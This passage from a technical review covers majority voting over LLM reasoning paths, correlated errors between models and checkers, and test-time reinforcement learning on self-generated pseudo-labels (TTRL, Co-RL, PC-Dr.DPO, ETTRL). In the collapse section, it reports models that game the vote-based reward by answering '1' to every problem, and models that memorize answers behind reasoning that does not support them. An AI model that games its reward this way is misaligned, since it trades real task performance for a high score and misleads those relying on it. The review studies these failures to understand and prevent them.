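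One rule was to sample eight paths, accept their majority answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise vote with 64. Qwen scored 36.8% with this rule, almost the same as with 64 votes every time, but needed only about 40 samples on average. The rule had little chance of beating 64 votes on accuracy, because when six of the first eight paths agree, a larger vote will usually return the same answer, and otherwise the rule takes the larger vote anyway.

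More telling is how often the majority was correct at each level of agreement:

| Vote share of the majority answer | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Llama-3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement fails. Althoubi suggests that reasoning causes the failure by concentrating errors, but neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The questions may also contribute, since experts wrote GPQA's wrong options to be plausible.

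Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a high value suggests uncertainty. Bahuguna averaged it over the whole reasoning path of about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer. The average was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so it mostly measured how predictable the reasoning text was.

Bahuguna then compared the log-probability of the chosen answer letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the typical odds in favor of the chosen letter were over 700 million to one. The reasoning had apparently settled the answer before Qwen wrote the letter.

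Across different questions, the odds carried some information, exceeding about 22,000 to one in 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones. But they did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A signal can therefore help identify hard questions without helping to choose among the answers to each one.

Althoubi tested whether using such signals to give more weight to samples that looked more reliable would improve the vote. Combining seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 tests, and none showed a significant improvement over plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the about 14 expected by chance.

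Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may still help slightly. The tests covered models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and didn't include methods that discard low-confidence samples.

Resampling from the middle of a path looks more promising. Iwase and colleagues (2026), whose work Bahuguna discusses, cut off reasoning paths partway and had the model finish them again. Correct paths reproduced their original answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The method is close to Alpha-SQL's reward, and the result supports using that reward on average. But how well resampling separated correct from wrong paths on the same question varied from 0.54 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

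### Mistakes shared by different models

A second model could catch a wrong majority if it made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. The average rate was 60% among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% by chance.

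Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. rStar's checker can likewise accept a mistake it shares with the model it checks.

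Ding found shared errors between newer models too, although the samples were tiny. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. With Claude Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

Choosing a checker from another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the probability that both accept one is

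$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.36$. They then both accept 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving one model's error rate instead reduces it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those average correlations within and across model families, using 15 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. They judged whether a model accepted a claim by training a simple classifier on its internal activations. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same one, lowered the rate at which both accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. This suggests that GPT-4 may have been rStar's best checker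 more because it was accurate than because it came from another family, although judging separate claims is a different task from completing a reasoning path.

Adding many more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models missed a question, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model was right.

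## Training a model on its own majority answer: TTRL and cases of collapse

When the training reward is a majority vote, a wrong majority answer changes the model's weights, and the changed model generates the votes for the next question. This training can greatly raise accuracy, but it can also produce a model that gives the same answer to every question.

### From a vote to a change in the weights

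The best-known method of this kind is Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, or TTRL. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on benchmark questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, a round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that the training treats as correct.
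3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights, using 32 of the 64 solutions.

This is the majority-match rule from the worked example, except that every solution starts from the question itself. (A later variant, ETTRL, samples from a tree, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) notes.)

For the last step, Zuo and colleagues mainly used GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares solutions to the same question with one another. If $K$ solutions have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the advantage of solution $k$ is

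$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

Suppose eight of ten solutions match the majority. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each matching solution has an advantage of 0.5 and each of the other two has −2. If all ten match, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

GRPO then makes the tokens of solutions with positive advantages more likely and those of solutions with negative advantages less likely. For every token, it computes

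$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the solution that contains the token, and $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each solution, then over the solutions, and adjusts the weights to make the result as large as possible, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond $1 \pm \delta$, which keeps each update small.

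After the update, the new model writes new solutions and holds a new vote. The pseudo-label for a question can therefore change during training.

### What TTRL achieved

TTRL greatly improved accuracy on math benchmarks:

| Accuracy before → after (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
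| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The results on GPQA were much weaker, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. That fits Bahuguna's finding that the majority answers of two small models were wrong on most GPQA questions.

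The trained models also did better than their own earlier votes. After training on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was over 20 points more accurate with a single solution than it had been with a 16-sample vote before training. If TTRL only taught a model to give its original majority answers more reliably, the model's accuracy could not exceed that of the original vote. Learning from some questions must therefore have helped the model answer others.

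Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36.3% of the medium problems in MATH-500 but only 25.9% of the easiest ones, and its solutions to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens out of a maximum of 3,072. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems and used 624 tokens on average. The original model may often have been able to solve an easy problem but failed to stop or to present its answer properly.

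In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which could already format an answer. Its MATH-500 score rose from 73.2% to 77.9%, a gain of 4.7 points instead of 40.

### Lucky hits

TTRL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 even though only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by what they call a "lucky hit". If the pseudo-label is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. At the start, 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given.

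Suppose we draw ten samples for the bee problem. Three give the wrong answer 90 (W), one gives the correct answer 75, and the other six each give a different wrong answer.

| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1.53 | −0.33 |
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.65 | +3.00 |
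| Other errors | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.33 |

Six of the ten rewards are right, but only the three wrong solutions that agree earn a reward. On this question, the update favors W and penalizes the correct solution as much as each of the six scattered errors.

The share of correct rewards is therefore a poor measure of what the model learns. Giving every solution a reward of 0 would be correct nine times out of ten here, but would teach the model nothing.

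Lucky hits also become rarer as a wrong answer becomes more popular. When the pseudo-label is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

$$1 - (\text{share of W}) - (\text{share of the correct answer}).$$

The share of correct rewards is 60% in this example, but it would be 15% if W grew to 80% of the samples and the correct answer fell to 5%. Before training on AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so there were many scattered errors to penalize. Training concentrates the answers, but at least 75% of the rewards stayed correct in Zuo and colleagues' run, which suggests that on most questions no wrong answer took over. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and uses external tools to correct the vote.

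### When training collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on larger sets of problems and tested the models on different problems. They trained with RLOO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as much with this reward as with the correct answers, whether they trained it on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from older AIME contests.

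On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with the correct answers kept improving accuracy gradually. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens and the number 1.

This behavior earns the maximum reward because every solution agrees with the majority. Around the time accuracy collapsed, the vote-based reward and the KL divergence both rose suddenly. KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

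Repeated exposure to the same problems can't be the cause. Each step used 16 problems, so 600 steps covered at most 9,600, and accuracy peaked before the model had seen the whole set once. On MATH, performance collapsed only after more than two passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that when problems are hard, learning to give consistent answers is easier for the model than learning to solve them.

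They tested this by training on the easiest third of DAPO, and the model didn't collapse in three passes. However, the reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to learn from. They acknowledge that it might still collapse with more training.

Wrong majorities on individual questions don't fully explain why a model would collapse to answering 1 everywhere. The popular wrong answer is 90 for the bee problem and 40 for the cycling problem. If training only strengthened the most common answer to each question, the model would give different answers to different questions. To answer 1 everywhere, it has to learn something that applies to all of them.

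When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, as TTRL does, the model settled on a single response to nearly every problem but kept its accuracy. They suggest that with so few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each one. Once all the samples agree, the advantages are zero and training effectively stops.

Training on a small test set can still fail. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was only 0.8%. Nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong. During training, the majority's vote share climbed toward 1 and accuracy fell to zero.

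Milder cases also occur. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's vote share on AIME 2024 rose much faster with vote-based rewards than with correct labels, but accuracy did not rise to match. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a collapse that mainly affected final answers. The models kept inserting a wrong but consistent answer, while the reasoning before it stayed largely intact and scores on other types of tasks barely changed.

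A model's earlier training also seems to matter. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with very few examples, with noisy labels, and with rewards the models generated themselves. Qwen models improved on new problems in math and science, which their pretraining had covered extensively. Llama models generally did not improve, and neither did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

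The models that failed often reached a high training reward sooner. Trained on eight math problems with correct labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward in 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 by then. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues found that the models whose reward rose quickly were memorizing answers and writing reasoning that didn't support them. A Llama base model that had failed generalized in all three settings after further math pretraining and fine-tuning on explicit reasoning.

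Relevant pretraining doesn't rule out collapse, however. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a great deal of it and still collapsed on DAPO.

### One question on its own

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) works out how voting changes the probability of the correct answer to a single question, for GRPO with only two possible answers and an odd number of samples $K$.

Suppose $C$ of the $K$ solutions are correct. If they are the majority, the mean reward is $C/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{C(K-C)}/K$. Multiplying the share of correct solutions by their advantage gives the average push toward the correct answer:

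$$\frac{C}{K}\cdot\frac{1-C/K}{\sqrt{C(K-C)}/K} = \frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}.$$

If the wrong answer wins the vote, the push has the same size but goes the other way. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the expected change during training is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{C\sim\mathrm{Bin}(K,p)}\!\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C-\frac K2\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right].$$

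The factor $p(1-p)$ converts a push on the log-odds into a change in probability. With three samples, the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \sqrt2\,\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1).$$

At $p = 0.6$, the correct answer gains probability at a rate of $0.016\eta$, and at $p = 0.4$ it loses probability at the same rate. For any odd $K \geq 3$, $p$ moves toward 1 if it starts above one half and toward 0 if it starts below. The change slows as $p$ nears 0 or 1 because more groups are unanimous, and unanimous groups have no effect.

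The proof leaves out GRPO's clipping, its penalty for moving away from a reference model, and any effect of training on other questions. The threshold of one half applies only to the two-answer case. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a related result for any number of answers, in which rewarding the most probable answer drives its probability to 1 whether or not it is correct.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues train two models at once and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. In the same two-answer setting, with equal learning rates, both models converge on the correct answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1. A model that starts at 0.2 therefore reaches the correct answer if its partner starts at 0.9. But if the two start at 0.6 and 0.3, both converge on the wrong answer, although the first would have reached the correct one by itself.

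In experiments with four language models, TTRL averaged 47.9% over seven benchmarks, and the best version of Co-RL averaged 49.8%. That version pairs models from different families and rewords the questions for one of them. TTRL collapsed late in training, and by the end Co-RL was about 22 points ahead on MATH-500 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Many questions in one update

If every question were isolated, TTRL could not beat the model's original vote. But all questions share the same weights, so *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies the combined update from a whole batch of questions.

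Each question contributes a gradient, which is a proposed change to all the weights, and training adds these gradients together. When the majority answer is correct, the vote and an answer key produce the same gradient, so the combined updates differ only because of questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues write the vote-based update as

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp .$$

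The shrinkage term $\beta$ makes the step in the right direction smaller, or larger if $\beta$ is negative. The misdirection term $E_\perp$ is the part of the update perpendicular to the update from the answer key.

How much misdirection remains depends on whether the errors from different questions point the same way. Let $B$ be the number of questions in the batch, $n$ the number of those with a wrong majority, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical sizes of an error and of a gradient from the answer key. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well the errors line up with one another and how well the answer-key gradients do. The size of the misdirection relative to the answer-key update is then $R$, where

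$$R^2 = \frac{n\,s_e^2\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho_e\big]}{B\,s_g^2\,\big[1+(B-1)\rho_g\big]}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful signal eventually grows in proportion to that number. The signal therefore outweighs the errors in a large enough batch, even if most majorities are wrong. If the errors share a direction, their sum grows as fast as the signal, and a larger batch can't remove them.

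The table shows the angle between the vote-based update and the one from an answer key when half the majorities are wrong, an error is as large as a normal gradient, there is no shrinkage, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. Wilson and colleagues measured about this value of $\rho_g$ for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Questions per update | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors that share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
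| 16 | 32° | 34° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 27° |

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues measured gradients in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction. Two answer-key updates differ when they come from different questions, so the researchers used the cosine between two such updates as a ceiling. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between the vote-based and answer-key updates was 0.600, and the ceiling was 0.606. After a correction for sampling noise, the estimated cosine was within 0.02 of 1 in all five models.

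They also deliberately corrupted correct rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random left the corrected cosine at about 1 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping the same share systematically, by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, reduced it to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

A question with a wrong majority can still benefit from training because, in batches of at least 64 questions, its own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions with a wrong majority and at least one correct solution, and the vote-based update was still expected to improve accuracy on 82% of them.

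Training also helped on problems outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), compared with the 7.3% expected from resampling alone.

The evidence is strong for the direction of individual updates but weaker for whole training runs. After 20 steps, vote-based training had raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training with an answer key. But it had raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points with the answer key. So most of the gain from vote-based training came from the model giving its majority answer more often on the first try.

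The main comparison also leaves out questions on which all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, because an answer key produces no update there. When all are wrong, a vote can still reward a popular wrong answer. Including the omitted questions for Qwen3-4B-Base raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the answer-key update, but the corrected cosine stayed close to 1.

Errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030 over nine steps, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for answer-key updates. Even this slight alignment could matter in a long training run, but these runs lasted only 26 steps.

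### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because a small group of samples happened to favor it. Wang and colleagues call the first problem population-majority bias and the second finite-rollout variation. For a question with two possible answers, let $b$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Let $v$ be the probability that the sampled majority differs from that most probable answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is

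$$u = b + (1-2b)\,v.$$

Sampling variation causes every wrong pseudo-label when the model's most probable answer is correct, but it helps when that answer is wrong, because it is then the only source of correct pseudo-labels.

Wang and colleagues state that population-majority bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a wrong answer can also have a high vote share. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* likewise says that consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

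Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, is therefore meant only to limit the harm from sampling variation. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of solutions to train a model to favor the "winner" over the "loser". Here, the winner gives the pseudo-label as its answer and the loser gives a different one.

Each pair $i$ has a score $\nu_i$ between 0 and 1, which is higher if the current update has already shifted the model toward the winner. The method weights the pairs for a question in proportion to

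$$\nu_i^{1/T}, \qquad T = 2 \times (\text{vote share of the majority answer}).$$

Suppose two pairs have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With a vote share of 0.9, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40. With a vote share of 0.25, their weights are 0.80 and 0.20. The lower vote share therefore concentrates training on the pair that needs less correction, and reduces an upper limit on the size of the update by a little over a fifth.

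Questions with weak majorities therefore tend to have less influence. But the weights reduce the influence of a correct answer with 40% of the votes more than that of a wrong answer with 90%. They also have no effect at the start of a round, before the model has changed, because every pair then has a score of one half.

After the first round, the method chooses the pseudo-label by how much the last update raised the probability of the solutions behind each answer, instead of just counting them. It also stores solutions from the first time all samples for a question agree. If the majority later changes, the method trains the model to reproduce the stored solutions, whether or not they were correct.

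Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 cases. It was ahead in 18, tied in four, and in the other two every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO. The differences were usually small, but on math questions from MMLU-Pro it avoided several failures:

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro math (%) | Before training | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
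|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5 | collapsed | 45.8 |

The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement, because PC-Dr.DPO also differs from TTRL in its training algorithm, its choice of pseudo-labels and its stored solutions. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, making $T$ the same for every question lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, but only from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500.

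### Do the three analyses conflict?

The three analyses mostly describe different conditions. Yang and colleagues' equation treats each question separately, which is most realistic when training repeats a small set of questions many times. In Wang and colleagues' AIME experiments, the models went through 30 problems 240 times, so even a weak push toward each problem's majority answer could add up.

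Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step from a collection of 29,000, and their runs ended before they had used every problem once. Other questions therefore influenced each answer far more than the question's own vote did. The researchers estimate that the part of the gradient shared across questions outweighs the question-specific part once a batch reaches 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. A benchmark with 30 problems can't provide a batch that large.

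Wilson and colleagues' result also does not contradict the fixed bias that Wang and colleagues describe. Drawing more samples for a question makes its pseudo-label more stable, even if the label is wrong. If the errors are unrelated, adding more questions to a batch can cancel the effects of wrong pseudo-labels on the weights without correcting the labels.

The collapse on DAPO is harder to explain. The problems were new to the model, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, but each update used only 16 of them. Learning to answer 1 to every problem also looks like an error with a shared direction, which is when Wilson and colleagues expect vote-based rewards to fail. They found little sign of such errors in the first 20 steps, but they didn't follow a run to collapse. Their results help explain why the early gains are real, but don't predict how long they will last.

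Updating the pseudo-labels during training involves a tradeoff. Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable with fixed labels from the original model, and accuracy was about the same. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as new ones (correct on 33% of questions, compared with 35%) but delivered only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for new ones. The model may learn less at each step from fixed labels, but it can't change them to match its own answers, so a model that answered 1 to every question would earn almost no reward.

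## Branching samples and majority-vote training combined: ETTRL

TTRL samples 64 complete solutions to every question, and many of them repeat the same opening steps. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reduces this repetition by letting solutions share their openings in a tree, then trains on the majority answer as TTRL does. In rStar and Alpha-SQL, rewards from earlier votes influence where the search goes next. ETTRL instead branches where the model was uncertain and takes only one vote, after every branch has finished.

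### How the tree saves tokens

For each question, the method has five steps:

1. The model writes $M$ complete responses, each of which becomes the trunk of a tree.
2. In each trunk, the method finds the $N$ tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least sure what to write. These are often words such as "but" or "however".
3. From each of these points, the model writes $B$ new continuations through to a final answer.
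4. All the finished responses, or leaves, vote, and the method rewards them as TTRL does.
5. GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the leaves.

Each of the $M$ trees has one trunk and $BN$ branches, so there are $M(1+BN)$ leaves. With $M = 12$, $N = 2$ and $B = 2$, that makes $12 \times 5 = 60$.

A branch costs only the tokens after its fork. If the forks are evenly spaced, they fall one third and two thirds of the way through the trunk. The two branches from the first fork each add two thirds of a response, and the two from the second each add one third, for a total of two full responses. With the trunk, five leaves cost as much as three separate responses, or 60%. The general ratio is

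$$\frac{1 + BN/2}{1 + BN}.$$

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the branching method in *TreeRL*, and their measurements support this estimate. They found that fork positions were roughly uniform. Six trees of the same shape used 22,268 tokens for 30 responses, while 16 separate responses used 19,858. The trees therefore used about 742 tokens per response, 60% of the 1,241 used by separate sampling. The saving in time is smaller because the tree grows in stages, while separate responses can all run at once.

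Strictly, the algorithm in both papers forks where the model wrote an improbable token and doesn't use entropy. A new continuation from that point will usually start with a more probable token, which could move some branches toward the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Sixty leaves are not sixty independent votes

If a trunk misreads the bee problem before its first fork, all five leaves will probably answer 90. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. Their standard correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work, also applies to votes among reasoning paths, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows. If $n$ leaves come from trees with $b$ leaves each, the effective number of votes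 is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the votes of two leaves from the same tree, for a fixed question. At an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 60 leaves count as $60/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 20$ votes.

| Correlation within a tree | Effective votes from 60 leaves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 1/6 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 |

The tokens used for these 60 leaves could instead generate 36 independent responses. The tree therefore gives a more precise vote for the same number of tokens only if the correlation is below one sixth. At a correlation of 0.5, the vote share of an answer with a true probability of 40% has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 8 for 36 independent responses.

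Liu and colleagues don't report this correlation, and agreement within a tree isn't enough to measure it. For example, in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) had Qwen3-32B continue its solutions from the first 10% of the text. At least six of eight continuations were correct on 70% of MATH-500 problems, but fresh solutions to easy problems would mostly agree too.

The correlation between votes probably depends on where the branches fork. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) compared completions started from different points in correct and incorrect solutions. Completions from early points reached the correct answer about equally often in both cases, and a difference appeared only at later points. Early forks should therefore give more independent votes, but they also save fewer tokens.

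Dependence between samples may do little harm when the vote has a clear winner. In *The Path of Least Resistance* (2026), votes among MATH-500 solutions that shared their first 256 tokens were 89.2% accurate, compared with 89.8% for a vote among all 40 samples.

The effective number of votes describes how stable a vote share is. *When More Sampling Hurts* distinguishes this stability from whether the most common answer is correct. Dependence between votes therefore adds to what Wang and colleagues call finite-rollout variation, not to population-majority bias.

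### How credit reaches a shared opening

ETTRL rewards whole responses rather than individual nodes, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. Liu and colleagues describe no adjustment for tokens that several responses share. A token before the first fork therefore receives an update from every leaf of its tree that is among the 32 used for training.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, work out what these updates add up to. If $k$ responses share an opening, their total advantage on each of its tokens is

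$$k \times \frac{\text{mean reward of those } k \text{ responses} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

This follows because a shared token has the same preceding text in all $k$ responses, so the responses' advantages add. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token. ETTRL's formula, however, averages within each response first, which gives tokens in shorter responses more weight.

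Suppose two trees for the bee problem have five leaves each, all ten leaves enter training, and all responses are the same length. The wrong answer, 90, wins the vote six to four.

| | Leaves ending in 75 | Leaves ending in 90 | Total advantage on the opening, from the vote | Total advantage on the opening, from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 4 | 1 | −4.08 | +4.08 |
| Tree B | 0 | 5 | +4.08 | −4.08 |

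The vote reverses the update on both openings. Each opening matters more in a tree because separate responses would spread the same total over ten openings instead of two.

Shared openings can cause problems even when the rewards are correct, because a good path may share its opening with several bad ones. Sullivan and Koller tested this by training a small model to choose a path through a four-level tree. In one setup, ordinary GRPO found the best path early but had stopped choosing it by the last 50 steps. When they divided each shared token's update by the number of responses that shared it, the model chose the best path 75% of the time. On math benchmarks, this correction beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. The correction could make ETTRL's updates more even, but it would not reverse the signs in the bee example.

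### Node values in TreeRL

TreeRL gives credit to individual steps and has an answer key. The value $V(s)$ of a step is the share of leaves below it that are correct. If $L(s)$ is the number of those leaves, the step's reward is

$$R(s) = \frac{\big[V(s) - V(\text{root})\big] + \big[V(s) - V(\text{parent})\big]}{\sqrt{L(s)}}.$$

The first difference compares the step with the average for the question, and the second compares it with the previous step. A step with five leaves appears in five training responses, so dividing by $\sqrt 5$ reduces its combined weight from 5 to about 2.2.

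With Qwen2.5-14B, TreeRL averaged 44.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for training on separate responses using a similar number of tokens. Removing the square root lowered TreeRL's average by 1.9 points. Training on only 16 of the 30 leaves lowered it by 3.2 points, so ETTRL may also score lower because it leaves out 28 of its 60 leaves.

If majority labels replaced the answer key, $V(s)$ would become the share of leaves that match the majority answer. If the majority were correct, every reward would stay the same. With the wrong majority in the bee example, the value of tree A's opening would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the value of tree B's opening would rise from 0 to 1.

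The comparison with the parent step would add another problem. Suppose that the one wrong leaf in tree A splits off at the first fork. With an answer key, its last step gets

$$(0 - 0.4) + (0 - 0.8) = -1.2.$$

With the majority label, it gets

$$(1 - 0.6) + (1 - 0.2) = +1.2.$$

This would be the highest reward in either tree, and it would go to the step where a promising solution went wrong.

### Why weak majorities get large advantages

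If a share $s$ of the responses match the majority answer, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}.$$

| Vote share of the majority answer | Advantage of each matching response | Advantage of each other response | Matching responses' combined push, divided by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
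| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.65 | −1.53 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |

On AIME, the majority's vote share started at about 10% and rose to about 70% during TTRL training. Each response that matched the majority therefore had the largest advantage at the start of training, when the pseudo-labels were least accurate. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the model overconfident early and leaves it stuck with poor answers.

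However, fewer responses receive that large advantage. Their combined advantage is smaller at a vote share of 10% than at 70%, so weak majorities don't have the most influence overall. The risk is that training strongly reinforces each of a handful of responses, including any bad reasoning in them.

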